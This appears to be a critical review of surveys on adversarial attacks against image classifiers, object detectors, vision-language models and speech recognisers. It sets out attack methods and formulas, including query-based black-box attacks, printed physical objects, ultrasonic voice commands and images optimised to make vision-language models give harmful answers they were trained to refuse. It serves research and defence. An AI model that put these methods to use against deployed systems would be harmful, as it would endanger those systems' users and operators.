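Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model, such as the network's structure. Akhtar and Mian call an attack black-box as long as the attacker lacks the model's parameters. In the sequel three years later, they and their co-authors reclassified attacks with partial knowledge as having a limited kind of white-box access. The "black-box" success rates in the two vision surveys may therefore come from attackers who know different things about the model.

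The definition of an adversarial example changed as well. Akhtar and Mian describe it as a slightly altered image. The sequel keeps the usual distance limit but adds a broader condition, which in the notation used earlier is roughly:

f(x′) ≠ y,  with x′ in S(x)

S(x) is the set of images that people would say have the same correct answer as x. It includes images with a conspicuous sticker and images generated from scratch, which a small distance budget would exclude. This definition is closer to what people mean by a mistake, but it is harder to test.

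The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a common vocabulary. It divides attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box, so the road-sign attack would be grey-box, as it is for Biggio and Roli. It classifies attackers' goals as harm to availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse for generative models, where the attacker wants an output that the developer tried to prevent. The taxonomy is voluntary, and terms in older papers keep their original meanings. The 2026 survey by Tekeste and colleagues also extends the subject to language models.

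### How the surveys treat broken defences

Defensive distillation is a good test of the 2018 surveys' reliability, because it was prominent and researchers had already broken it when the surveys came out. The defender trains a network, records the probabilities it gives each class for the training images, and trains the network again on those probabilities. Papernot and McDaniel are the first two names on both *SoK* and the paper that proposed the defence.

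Biggio and Roli report the failure of distillation twice, in their history of attacks and in their discussion of defences that hide the gradient. Akhtar and Mian are inconsistent. In their chapter on attacks, they write that distillation "almost completely fails" against Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and they mention another attack that always fooled distilled networks when the attacker had full access. In their chapter on defences, they write that distillation makes networks more resilient and that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it. The weaker wording is odd, since they thank Carlini for his feedback on the survey. By 2021, Akhtar, Mian and their co-authors were writing that the attacks "completely break" distillation.

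Biggio and Roli do worse on MagNet, a defence that rejects images unlike the clean ones it has seen and adjusts those that differ only slightly. They list it among methods that reject unusual inputs but don't mention that Carlini and Wagner had broken it. Akhtar and Mian do, and explain that the attack needed only slightly larger changes to the image.

The two surveys also differ on SafetyNet, which looks for unusual patterns of activity inside a network. Akhtar and Mian say it detects several attacks effectively. Biggio and Roli cite it as an example of gradient masking and write that attackers can easily bypass such defences with a surrogate model. One of the three papers they cite for this dates from 2013, four years before SafetyNet, so it cannot include a test of SafetyNet. Their argument may be right in general, but an attack on SafetyNet itself would be stronger evidence.

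Akhtar and Mian also mention that Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten defences with new attacks, but they do not name the ten. Readers therefore cannot tell from that remark which of the many detectors described in the survey's chapter on defences were affected.

The 2021 sequel repeats this problem on a larger scale. Its section on adaptive attacks lists thirteen recent defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, but at least four of them reappear without a warning in the chapter on defences. One replaces a standard component of the network with a discontinuous function to hinder attacks that follow the gradient. Another uses a new loss function, a third lowers the network's numerical precision, and the fourth blends each input with other images before classifying it. The closing discussion mentions the thirteen failures again, but someone who reads only the paragraph on one of these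 defences would not learn that it had failed.

All thirteen defences had appeared at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The sequel favoured prominent venues as a safeguard, yet better attacks succeeded against every one of these defences. Selecting by venue may remove careless papers, but it is a poor guide to whether a defence will last.

The sequel also makes the opposite mistake, treating an intact guarantee as broken. It describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as a way to break certified defences, although it also explains that the attack makes changes larger than the certificate covers. The altered image gets the wrong label and a new certificate, which can be valid, that no small further change will alter that label. The attack shows that a certified label can be wrong, which users need to know, but it doesn't refute the original guarantee.

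The surveys use words such as "proposed" and "claimed" both for results that nobody has checked and for results that others have confirmed, so these words are little help in judging how reliable a result is. Some survey authors also review their own work. Akhtar and Mian, for example, give their own defence against universal perturbations (a single change that fools a network on most images) a separate subsection and an illustration, but mention no attack on it or weakness in it.

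### Copied mistakes and unclear numbers

A survey can repeat an error from the original paper. Szegedy and colleagues mistakenly asked for the smallest constant c instead of the largest, and Akhtar and Mian repeated the mistake in their survey and again in its 2021 sequel. The mistake has little effect on either survey's account of the attack, but anyone who programmed the search from the description would look at the wrong end of the range.

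Akhtar and Mian's summary table has more serious problems, because it contradicts their own text:

| Attack | In the table | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues' original attack | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
| Fast gradient sign method | Targeted | Raises the loss for the correct label, so untargeted |
| Least-likely-class method | Untargeted | Aims at one chosen label |

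The table also rates the strength of each attack with asterisks. Akhtar and Mian say they based these ratings on their impression of the literature, so the ratings are useful as expert opinion but can't be cited as measurements.

They sometimes settle a question by counting the papers on each side. For example, they conclude that linearity "does promote" vulnerability because several independent papers blame it, although they also describe work that disagrees. Such a count is weak evidence, because several papers can share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. The sequel more carefully concludes that no single theory explains everything researchers have observed.

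The percentages in surveys need even more care. Akhtar and Mian report that changing one pixel fooled networks on 70.97 per cent of the images tested, but they don't give the size of the images. The sequel adds that the attack generally works better on images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. One pixel is a much larger share of such an image than of an ordinary photograph. Akhtar and Mian also report that between 84 and 96 per cent of adversarial examples fooled image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, without saying what the images showed or how much the attackers changed them.

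The surveys do better with three defences for handwritten digits. Kolter and Wong proved more than 90 per cent accuracy against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that changes of that size could cause at most 35 per cent errors, or at least 65 per cent accuracy, so the two results are directly comparable. Mądry and colleagues reached 89 per cent against changes of up to 0.3, but they measured this by running attacks and did not prove it. Their figure can't be compared directly with the other two because it allows changes three times as large and rests on weaker evidence.

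Surveys can also add figures that nobody can trace. For networks trained on ImageNet, the sequel gives the rule of thumb that adversarial examples made on one version of the Inception network reduce accuracy by about 50 per cent on the next version, but by only about 25 per cent on a ResNet, which has a different design. These figures are probably a fair guide to what a specialist would expect, but the authors drew them from many papers and deliberately did not attach them to particular methods.

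### Delay and repetition

Publication dates can make a survey look more current than it is. Papernot and colleagues posted *SoK* in November 2016, but *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) dates it to 2018, when it appeared at a conference. The 2016 text could not cover Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training, which came out in 2017. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of deep learning by Yuan and colleagues, was online in December 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. If researchers were posting about 35 papers a month, as early counts suggest, they posted more than 400 between those dates.

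A survey can be nearly current when it is published. Akhtar and Mian's manuscript dates from August 2017, and the version published in 2018 covers work up to about the start of that year. But any survey of defences can be out of date within months, because a single new attack can defeat a defence that the survey judged effective.

Surveys also repeat one another. The 2021 survey criticises later reviews for often following its authors' first survey closely. If five surveys describe the same defence as effective, they may all depend on one experiment in the original paper, so their agreement adds little evidence. Repetition is also weak evidence for the disputed start date of 2013. Yuan and colleagues do cite Lowd and Meek's early work and the 2013 study of PDF detectors, so their readers can find the older research.

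Claims to be first also tend to broaden when repeated. In 2018, Akhtar and Mian called their work the first comprehensive survey of attacks on deep learning in computer vision. The 2021 sequel called that survey the "first-ever peer-reviewed literature survey on this topic", which is harder to defend if the topic is adversarial attacks in general.

### What the surveys are good for

The surveys are still the quickest introduction to the subject. Akhtar and Mian describe a dozen attacks in roughly the order in which researchers invented them, which makes the later ones easier for a newcomer to understand. Biggio and Roli connect the work of two groups of researchers who had often worked separately, and someone who reads only recent papers on images could easily miss the earlier group's work. Each survey's definitions are useful within that survey but don't always apply in the others.

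Surveys can also reveal habits that are invisible in any single paper. The 2021 sequel found that researchers usually test "black-box" transfer attacks between models trained on the same ImageNet pictures. These attacks aren't truly black-box, because the attacker knows all of the target's training data. The survey recommends attacking models trained on data the attacker has not seen, perhaps with an unknown number of classes. Query counts mean very little without the image size, since the survey also found that researchers accepted 20,000 to more than 100,000 queries per image when attacking ImageNet models, compared with about 1,000 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

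An SoK that runs its own experiments can also test the claims it reviews. Suya and colleagues did this for image classifiers in their 2024 SoK, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They grouped attacks by how detailed the model's answers are, whether the attacker can keep sending queries, and how much useful data the attacker already has. This showed them which attacks could be compared fairly. In one case, they gave a supposedly weaker attack surrogate models, and another paper's claim to have beaten it no longer held.

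They also studied models that reveal only their few highest scores. They adapted attacks designed for models that reveal every score and got the best results so far in this setting, but attacks that use only the final label still did better. An attacker who sees several scores can ignore everything but the label, so more information should never leave the attacker worse off. The poor results therefore reflect how little researchers had worked on this setting, and do not mean that such models are safer.

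## How did research on images develop?

Images became the main test-bed for practical reasons. An attacker can raise a pixel from 100 to 101 and still have a valid picture, whereas someone attacking a PDF detector could only add keywords. A neural network's loss also has a gradient with respect to every pixel, so the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent can be applied directly to images. Limits on the attacker, such as "no pixel value changes by more than 8", are also easy to state and check.

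Shared datasets and network designs made results easy to compare. Most papers used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) each introduced a new attack and tried it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 network designs that Carlini and Wagner had used to test theirs.

In the first experiments on photographs, researchers computed a separate change for each picture, had full access to the classifier, gave it the altered picture as a digital file and attacked a single label. Later researchers dropped these conditions one at a time.

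### One change for many pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change v that would fool a network on most natural images. It had to satisfy two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the budget, P is the probability for a randomly chosen image, and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. The algorithm builds v up gradually:

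1. Start with v at zero and add it to the first image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that moves the image into another class, and add that change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
4. Continue with the next image, and repeat the whole pass until v fools enough of them.

The team computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across six networks, v changed the labels of 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of the test pictures. When computed from only 500 training pictures, it still changed GoogLeNet's label more than 30 per cent of the time, although at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no picture in that set. These rates count every change of label, even from a wrong label to the right one, so they aren't quite error rates.

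The perturbations also transferred between networks, though unevenly. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6 per cent of labels on each of the other five networks, while one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39 and 46 per cent. The networks gave most of the altered pictures one of a few labels, which the team guessed cover large regions of the space of possible images. Retraining a network on pictures that contained universal perturbations helped only a little, since a newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent before.

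*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) removed the need for training pictures by working from the features the network had learned. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, describe a more recent version, in which one altered picture keeps its effect when the accompanying text changes.

### Attacks without access to the model

A universal perturbation is easy to use, but computing one still takes white-box access to some network. An outsider can instead train a substitute on the target's answers, as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with only a few images and created new ones to query:

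x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x))

F(x) is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the step size. The step moves the image in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's label for the new image helps locate the target's boundary between classes. Each round doubles the collection of images. The team also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitute did not learn from it.

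They tested the method on MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier that was 94.97 per cent accurate but whose internals they could not see. Then, acting as the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them over six rounds into 6,400 labelled images. The substitute classifier trained on these images recognised only 67 per cent of test digits, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.7 per cent of the adversarial examples made using the substitute. This rose to 84.2 per cent when they started from 150 real MNIST digits instead.

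The 84 per cent figure that Akhtar and Mian repeat comes from an attack on a digit classifier that the attackers had ordered themselves, and they could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the earlier attack on Google, which targeted a service meant for training on the user's own data, from its own attack on Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own large collections.

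Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the substitute's design has a limited effect on success, but their own results seem to weaken that claim. Across nine substitute designs, the error rate they caused on another digit network ranged from 43 to 76 per cent, and the best substitute had the same design as the target. When the ZOO team ran the substitute method on a different digit network, with an even larger budget of 0.4, it succeeded 40.6 per cent of the time. The ZOO team was testing a competing method, but its result is another reason not to treat 84 per cent as typical.

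An attacker who can see the target's scores for each class doesn't need a substitute. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from pairs of queries:

gᵢ ≈ ( J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

J is a loss computed from the scores, h is a small step, and eᵢ changes only the i-th value. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes pictures with 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates 128 values at a time. It also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the picture.

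On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 88.9 per cent of the time, with a limit of about 20 minutes per picture. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded every time with changes about a third as large. ZOO took much longer when the aim was a particular wrong label, and it took more than four hours to make the network label one difficult picture of a bagel as a grand piano.

Brendel and colleagues assumed an even weaker attacker, who sees only the final label. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the target already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original picture in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the final changes were typically smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings, but the attack needed an enormous number of queries to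 the target.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | Labels | MetaMind's digit classifier | 6,400 in total, from 100 hand-drawn digits |
| ZOO | Scores for all classes | Inception-v3 | Up to about 384,000 per picture |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | ResNet-50 | About 1.2 million per picture |

The Boundary Attack finds changes that are hard to see long before it finishes, so its total number of queries overstates what an attacker needs. Brendel and colleagues also tried it on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, and showed five successful examples for each. Most of these changes were far larger than those on ImageNet, typically 3 to 10 per cent of the pixel range, and left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

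Query counts matter because services limit them. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, a rate at which 1.2 million queries take about eleven hours. A service might also notice so many similar pictures. Their attack learns from the steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. At the boundary between two labels, it tries many random directions u and averages them:

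direction ≈ average of φ(x + h·u) · u

φ is +1 if the target gets the altered picture wrong and −1 if it doesn't. Successful directions therefore count in favour and failed ones count against, so both tell the attacker something. *ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by comparing two directions at an approximate boundary, and reports better results than four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

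Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, still list transfer, queries and gradient estimation as the main black-box techniques.

Researchers also still use easy benchmarks. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies of attacks that alter one pixel or very few, and complained of too many toy datasets and inconsistent measurements. They say that removing duplicates cut their search results from 3,929 to 282, but the database Scopus alone had supplied 657. Databases rarely list the same paper twice, so several hundred of the results they removed were probably not duplicates.

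### From files to objects

To fool a classifier that receives images from a camera, an altered picture may have to work despite printing and changes in distance and light. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the photographs automatically. They then calculated the "destruction rate", which is the share of pictures classified correctly in the photograph, among those that the classifier got right before the alteration and wrong after it. The classifier still got many of the photographed pictures wrong, although the attack was not designed to account for the camera.

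Kurakin and colleagues worked in fairly gentle conditions, with normal indoor light and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the angle and lighting as unconstrained. Kurakin's team did not control them carefully, but they didn't look for difficult angles or lighting either, so the review makes the result sound more general than it was.

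*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six pictures, an iPhone and budgets of 2 to 16 steps, but got a different result. Printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, and the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. The attack worked once the researchers computed the loss from the photographed version and the gradient as if printing and photographing changed nothing. Accuracy then fell to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to overturn the 2016 result, but the two experiments together suggest that whether perturbations survive depends a good deal on the equipment and the classifier.

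Changes of angle are harder to survive. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with them by a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations t, such as rotations, distances and lighting, and looks for the x′ that maximises an average over all of them:

average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

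The first term rewards the wrong label in each transformed view. The second penalises visible differences between the altered and original objects in that view, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step, the attack samples random views, computes the gradient through each and follows the average gradient. A change that works only from straight ahead scores badly because it fails in most of the sampled views. For a solid object, x is the surface pattern and t renders the object from a random position.

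The researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. Inception-v3 had correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects every time.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

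According to the caption of the paper's opening picture, the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the count does not support this. The results are still striking, though they come from only two objects and a classifier whose gradients the attackers could compute. The team also tested 200 combinations of object and wrong label in simulation, where the average success rate was 83.4 per cent and some combinations did much worse. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object.

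Other researchers gave up on altering the whole surface. Sharif and colleagues had already printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and Evtimov and colleagues worked on road signs, where an attacker can add stickers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, collected 69 papers on physical attacks and divided them into three main types:

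- **Patches** are printed pictures that the attacker sticks on an object or holds up. They are easy to make, but may fail on curved surfaces or from the side.
- **Camouflage** covers the object with a pattern, for instance on clothes or a car. It suits curved surfaces better.
- **Optical attacks** project light or a laser onto the object. The attacker can switch them on and off, but other light can spoil them.

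Wang and colleagues also describe two penalties that help a pattern still work after it is printed and captured by a camera. One discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the other discourages sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture.

Tests of physical attacks cover a limited set of conditions. Wang and colleagues list typical simulated rotations of only 15 degrees either way. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a wider test by Jan and colleagues, who photographed printed pictures every 15 degrees from −60 to 60. Even success at all nine angles wouldn't show that an attack works in rain or from a moving car. Wang and colleagues want common test data and a common procedure, without which a patch tested on a desk can't be fairly ranked against one tested on a road. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that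 physical attacks had "successfully bridged the gap" to real-world threats, which is more than small tests like these can show.

### Beyond a single label

Many vision systems do more than classify an image. An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model labels every pixel. An attacker can still use gradients against these systems, but needs a different loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the general objective as moving the output as far as possible from the original one, or as close as possible to a chosen one.

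An attack on an object detector could make it miss an object, misclassify one or report one that isn't there. Hiding an object can be harder than changing its label, because a detector may propose several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, and the attack has to suppress all of them to hide the person.

These attacks also need different scores. Guo and colleagues list the share of objects that disappear, the increase in false detections and the fall in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and classifies objects. An average can hide the most important error. If a detector misses one of 50 objects, the loss is only 2 per cent, even if that object is the only pedestrian.

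A common score for segmentation is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and an attack shifts the predicted region sideways by 50 pixels. The two regions share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so the score falls from 1 to one third. The model still labels the object correctly, so measuring only label accuracy would not reveal the error.

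Attackers have more possible goals with vision-language models, which take a picture and a written prompt and answer in text. An altered picture can lead the model to give a wrong description or an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask, so some attacks optimise the picture over a set of prompts, much as earlier attacks optimised a universal perturbation over many pictures or a printed turtle over many views. Zhang and colleagues describe another method, which optimises the picture to make a collection of harmful texts more likely, in the hope that the model will also give harmful answers to other prompts.

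Attacks on models that give written answers use the same pixel budget as attacks on classifiers, but need a different test for success. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, while a written answer can be partly wrong or only mildly harmful. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same pictures and budget because their criteria for judging the answers differ.

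## How did the attacks carry over to speech?

Attacks on speech developed in roughly the opposite order to attacks on images. Researchers altered image files for about three years before they printed the results and showed them to a camera. Early attacks on voice assistants already worked through a loudspeaker, but they used new sounds that people heard as noise or could not hear at all. In 2018, researchers were first able to make a small change to an ordinary recording so that it was transcribed as any sentence they chose, but that attack failed when someone played the recording aloud.

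### From sound to sentence

A recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second. A typical speech recogniser of the late 2010s turns it into text in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames, often 20 milliseconds long.
2. Reduce each frame to a few features that describe its mix of frequencies, on a scale that roughly follows human hearing.
3. Run the features through a neural network, which gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a "blank". The network is usually recurrent, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier frames.
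4. Decode the result by choosing a likely sequence, merging repeated letters and dropping the blanks. With "-" for a blank, "ll-oo-c-kk" becomes "lock".

An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular sentence has to change many linked outputs, while an attacker targeting an image classifier has to change only one label. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that researchers have often attacked, produces 50 sets of letter probabilities a second, one for each frame of audio. If a change to the audio had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each frame right, it would get a whole second right only about 60 per cent of the time. The decoder makes the attack somewhat easier, because many different letter sequences reduce to the same word.

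Hearing also differs from sight. People hear frequencies from about 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz, and a loud sound can hide quieter ones close to it in pitch (auditory masking). The size of a change therefore does not reliably predict whether anyone will notice it. Playing the sound through air adds echoes, background noise and distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone.

Speaker identification systems share the early steps but return the speaker's name, and speaker verification systems check whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Neither needs a decoder, so both are more like image classifiers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that the strongest attacks reduced one system's accuracy from 94 per cent to zero.

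Optimisation attacks on either type of system use the model's gradients or its answers to queries to search for a harmful change. Other attacks exploit the microphone, or the differences between the system's features and human hearing. These other attacks depend less on which neural network the system uses, so they often work without access to it.

### Commands that people miss

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues built on work by Vaidya and colleagues. They reduced a spoken command to features like those a recogniser uses, then turned the features back into sound, which removed much of what a human listener relies on. They played three commands to two phones about three metres away, with background noise, and asked people online to transcribe the same commands. The phones recognised 60 per cent of the garbled commands and 85 per cent of the normal ones. People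 understood 41 per cent of the garbled commands and 81 per cent of the normal ones.

The results behind those averages varied widely by command. The garbled "OK Google" worked on the phones 95 per cent of the time, and only 22 per cent of people understood it. But 94 per cent of people understood the garbled "Call 911", a higher share than understood the normal version. The researchers had thought this command was unintelligible and admitted they were wrong, which shows how hard it is to judge a distorted sentence when you already know what it says.

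They also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of how it worked. This time they built the sound from scratch and made each speech sound much shorter than a person would. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 attempts, while only 1 of 377 human transcriptions conveyed the right meaning. The command took 32 hours to make, and the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room.

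Hidden commands are still audible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used ultrasound, which people can't hear, and relied on a flaw in microphones. A perfect microphone would produce an output proportional to the incoming signal s, but a real one behaves roughly like this:

output = A·s + B·s²

The squared term creates new frequencies. For example, tones at 20 and 22 kilohertz produce another at 2 kilohertz, which is within the range of speech. A suitably prepared ultrasonic signal can therefore become an ordinary voice command inside the microphone. The team tested seven recognition systems on 16 kinds of device, and each attack worked on at least one system. They started a video call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system.

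*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives the attack's range as about 175 centimetres, while a 2021 survey gives 150. At either range, the attacker needs a loudspeaker close to the device.

In DolphinAttack, the recogniser correctly transcribes a command that nobody nearby hears. Because the recogniser makes no mistake, the command is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and making the neural network more robust would not help.

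### Small changes to ordinary recordings

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech with full access to the network. Given a recording x and a target sentence t, they looked for a change δ:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t)  subject to  dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The loss is low when the network assigns a high total probability to the sequences that reduce to t. The limit τ is the maximum loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels. Whenever the researchers found a solution, they lowered τ and tried again.

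Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech output every one exactly. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth as high. Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was easier, and making it transcribe classical music as speech was harder.

The fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech transcribe audio incorrectly but could not make it output a chosen sentence. Moving in the direction of the gradient reduced the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off. The linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for images therefore doesn't account for targeted attacks on this recogniser.

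Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech could also undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner could make the altered recordings withstand such noise or MP3 compression, but only by making the changes about 10 or 15 decibels louder. They did not produce a recording that still worked when played through the air.

They described the changes as nearly inaudible, but a later listening test suggests otherwise. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used auditory masking to hide the change behind louder sounds. They calculated how loud a change could be at each frequency and moment before a listener would hear it, and then minimised:

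loss(x + δ, t) + α · (average amount by which δ exceeds the masking threshold)

The weight α sets the balance between fooling the recogniser and staying hidden. A change can be fairly loud under this rule, provided that the original recording covers it. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings against Lingvo, a more recent recogniser. The team then recruited 80 people online to compare the results with the 2018 attack:

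| Listeners' answers | Unaltered audio | With masking | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Called the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original as more natural | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |

Masking made the changes hard to notice, although people could still sometimes pick out the original when they heard both versions.

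Playback was harder. Qin's team simulated echoes in many different rooms and optimised the change over all of them, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with views of a turtle. In simulated rooms that the attack had not used, it succeeded 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the earlier versions. Adding masking reduced the success rate to about 50 per cent, and 83 per cent of listeners still heard noise. The paper's title includes both "imperceptible" and "robust", but no set of examples was fully both, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not solved playback in a real room.

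### The surveys and the question of transfer

*The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2021) systematizes research on attacks against automatic speech recognition (ASR). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge, as is usual, but also by how the audio sounds to a listener and whether it is delivered as a file, through the air or over a telephone line. It also describes a "no-box" attacker, who knows less than a black-box attacker. For example, someone trying to evade telephone surveillance may never see the system's transcriptions.

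They emailed the researchers behind each attack to ask whether it would work in conditions the original paper had not tested. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it means many of the entries in their tables are opinions. They also judge signal-processing attacks the most promising against systems whose workings are unknown, and the two main examples come from Abdullah, Traynor and others on their own team.

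Their main experiment tested transferability. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then made 17,243 adversarial recordings, aimed at 11 sentences such as "open the door", and played them to the other copies. None produced the target sentence, or even put it among the ten most likely transcriptions. Using the same random seed made no difference. Nor did projected gradient descent, with about 240,000 more recordings. (That total omits 64,293 recordings for "open the door" listed in the same table, but none of those transferred either.)

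Attacks did sometimes transfer when the target was a sentence that the recogniser already considered likely:

| Target sentence | Quieter changes | Louder changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated command | 0% | 0% |
| Third most likely transcription | 3% | 31% |
| Second most likely transcription | 6.5% | 40% |

Abdullah and colleagues stress the 6.5 per cent and conclude that none of these attacks will generally transfer. That conclusion is too strong given the 40 per cent. They also counted only exact matches with the target sentence, whereas many of the high transfer rates for images count any wrong label. Their experiment shows that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech transfer badly, but it doesn't show that the other copies transcribe an altered recording correctly.

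One proposed explanation for why attacks seldom transfer between speech recognisers is that small random differences in how graphics processors carry out training give each copy different boundaries between transcriptions. That can't be the whole explanation, because image networks train on the same kind of hardware and attacks do transfer between them. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) later identified six factors that affect targeted transfer, including recurrent networks, the recogniser's feature extraction and its vocabulary size.

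*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that targeted attacks do transfer between newer recognisers such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which learn from unlabelled recordings before they learn to transcribe. The attacks transferred up to 80 per cent of the time, with noise 30 decibels below the speech. Further experiments pointed to the early training on unlabelled speech as the main cause. The SoK had advised defenders to concentrate on other attacks, partly because optimisation attacks did not transfer. That advice was reasonable for DeepSpeech but is risky for these later models.

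The SoK also covers speaker recognition, but found little research on it. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), another SoK, leaves out speaker verification because it is a different task. In 2022, Tan and colleagues surveyed attacks and defences in speaker recognition. Lan, Zhang and colleagues did the same that year in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, and proposed separate criteria for judging attacks and defences.

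### Defences for voice systems

Some early defences relied on the user. Carlini and colleagues considered having a phone beep when it accepts a command, which helps only if the user is there and can undo the action. They also tried a spoken challenge and a classifier that detected their own hidden commands with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

A detector of this kind is itself a learned model, so an adaptive attacker can try to fool it too. Abdullah and colleagues made this criticism of several systems that try to tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker, one of which works only within six centimetres. For three of the five defences in their table, they found no information about adaptive attackers. A fourth, which checks whether the parts of a recording fit together over time, worked only against attackers who did not know about it.

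The exception was Blue and colleagues' method for recognising loudspeakers. It worked at five metres and withstood an adaptive attacker. Traynor co-wrote both that paper and the SoK that praises it. The SoK estimates that an attacker's loudspeaker might be about six metres away in an average American room, slightly beyond the tested range.

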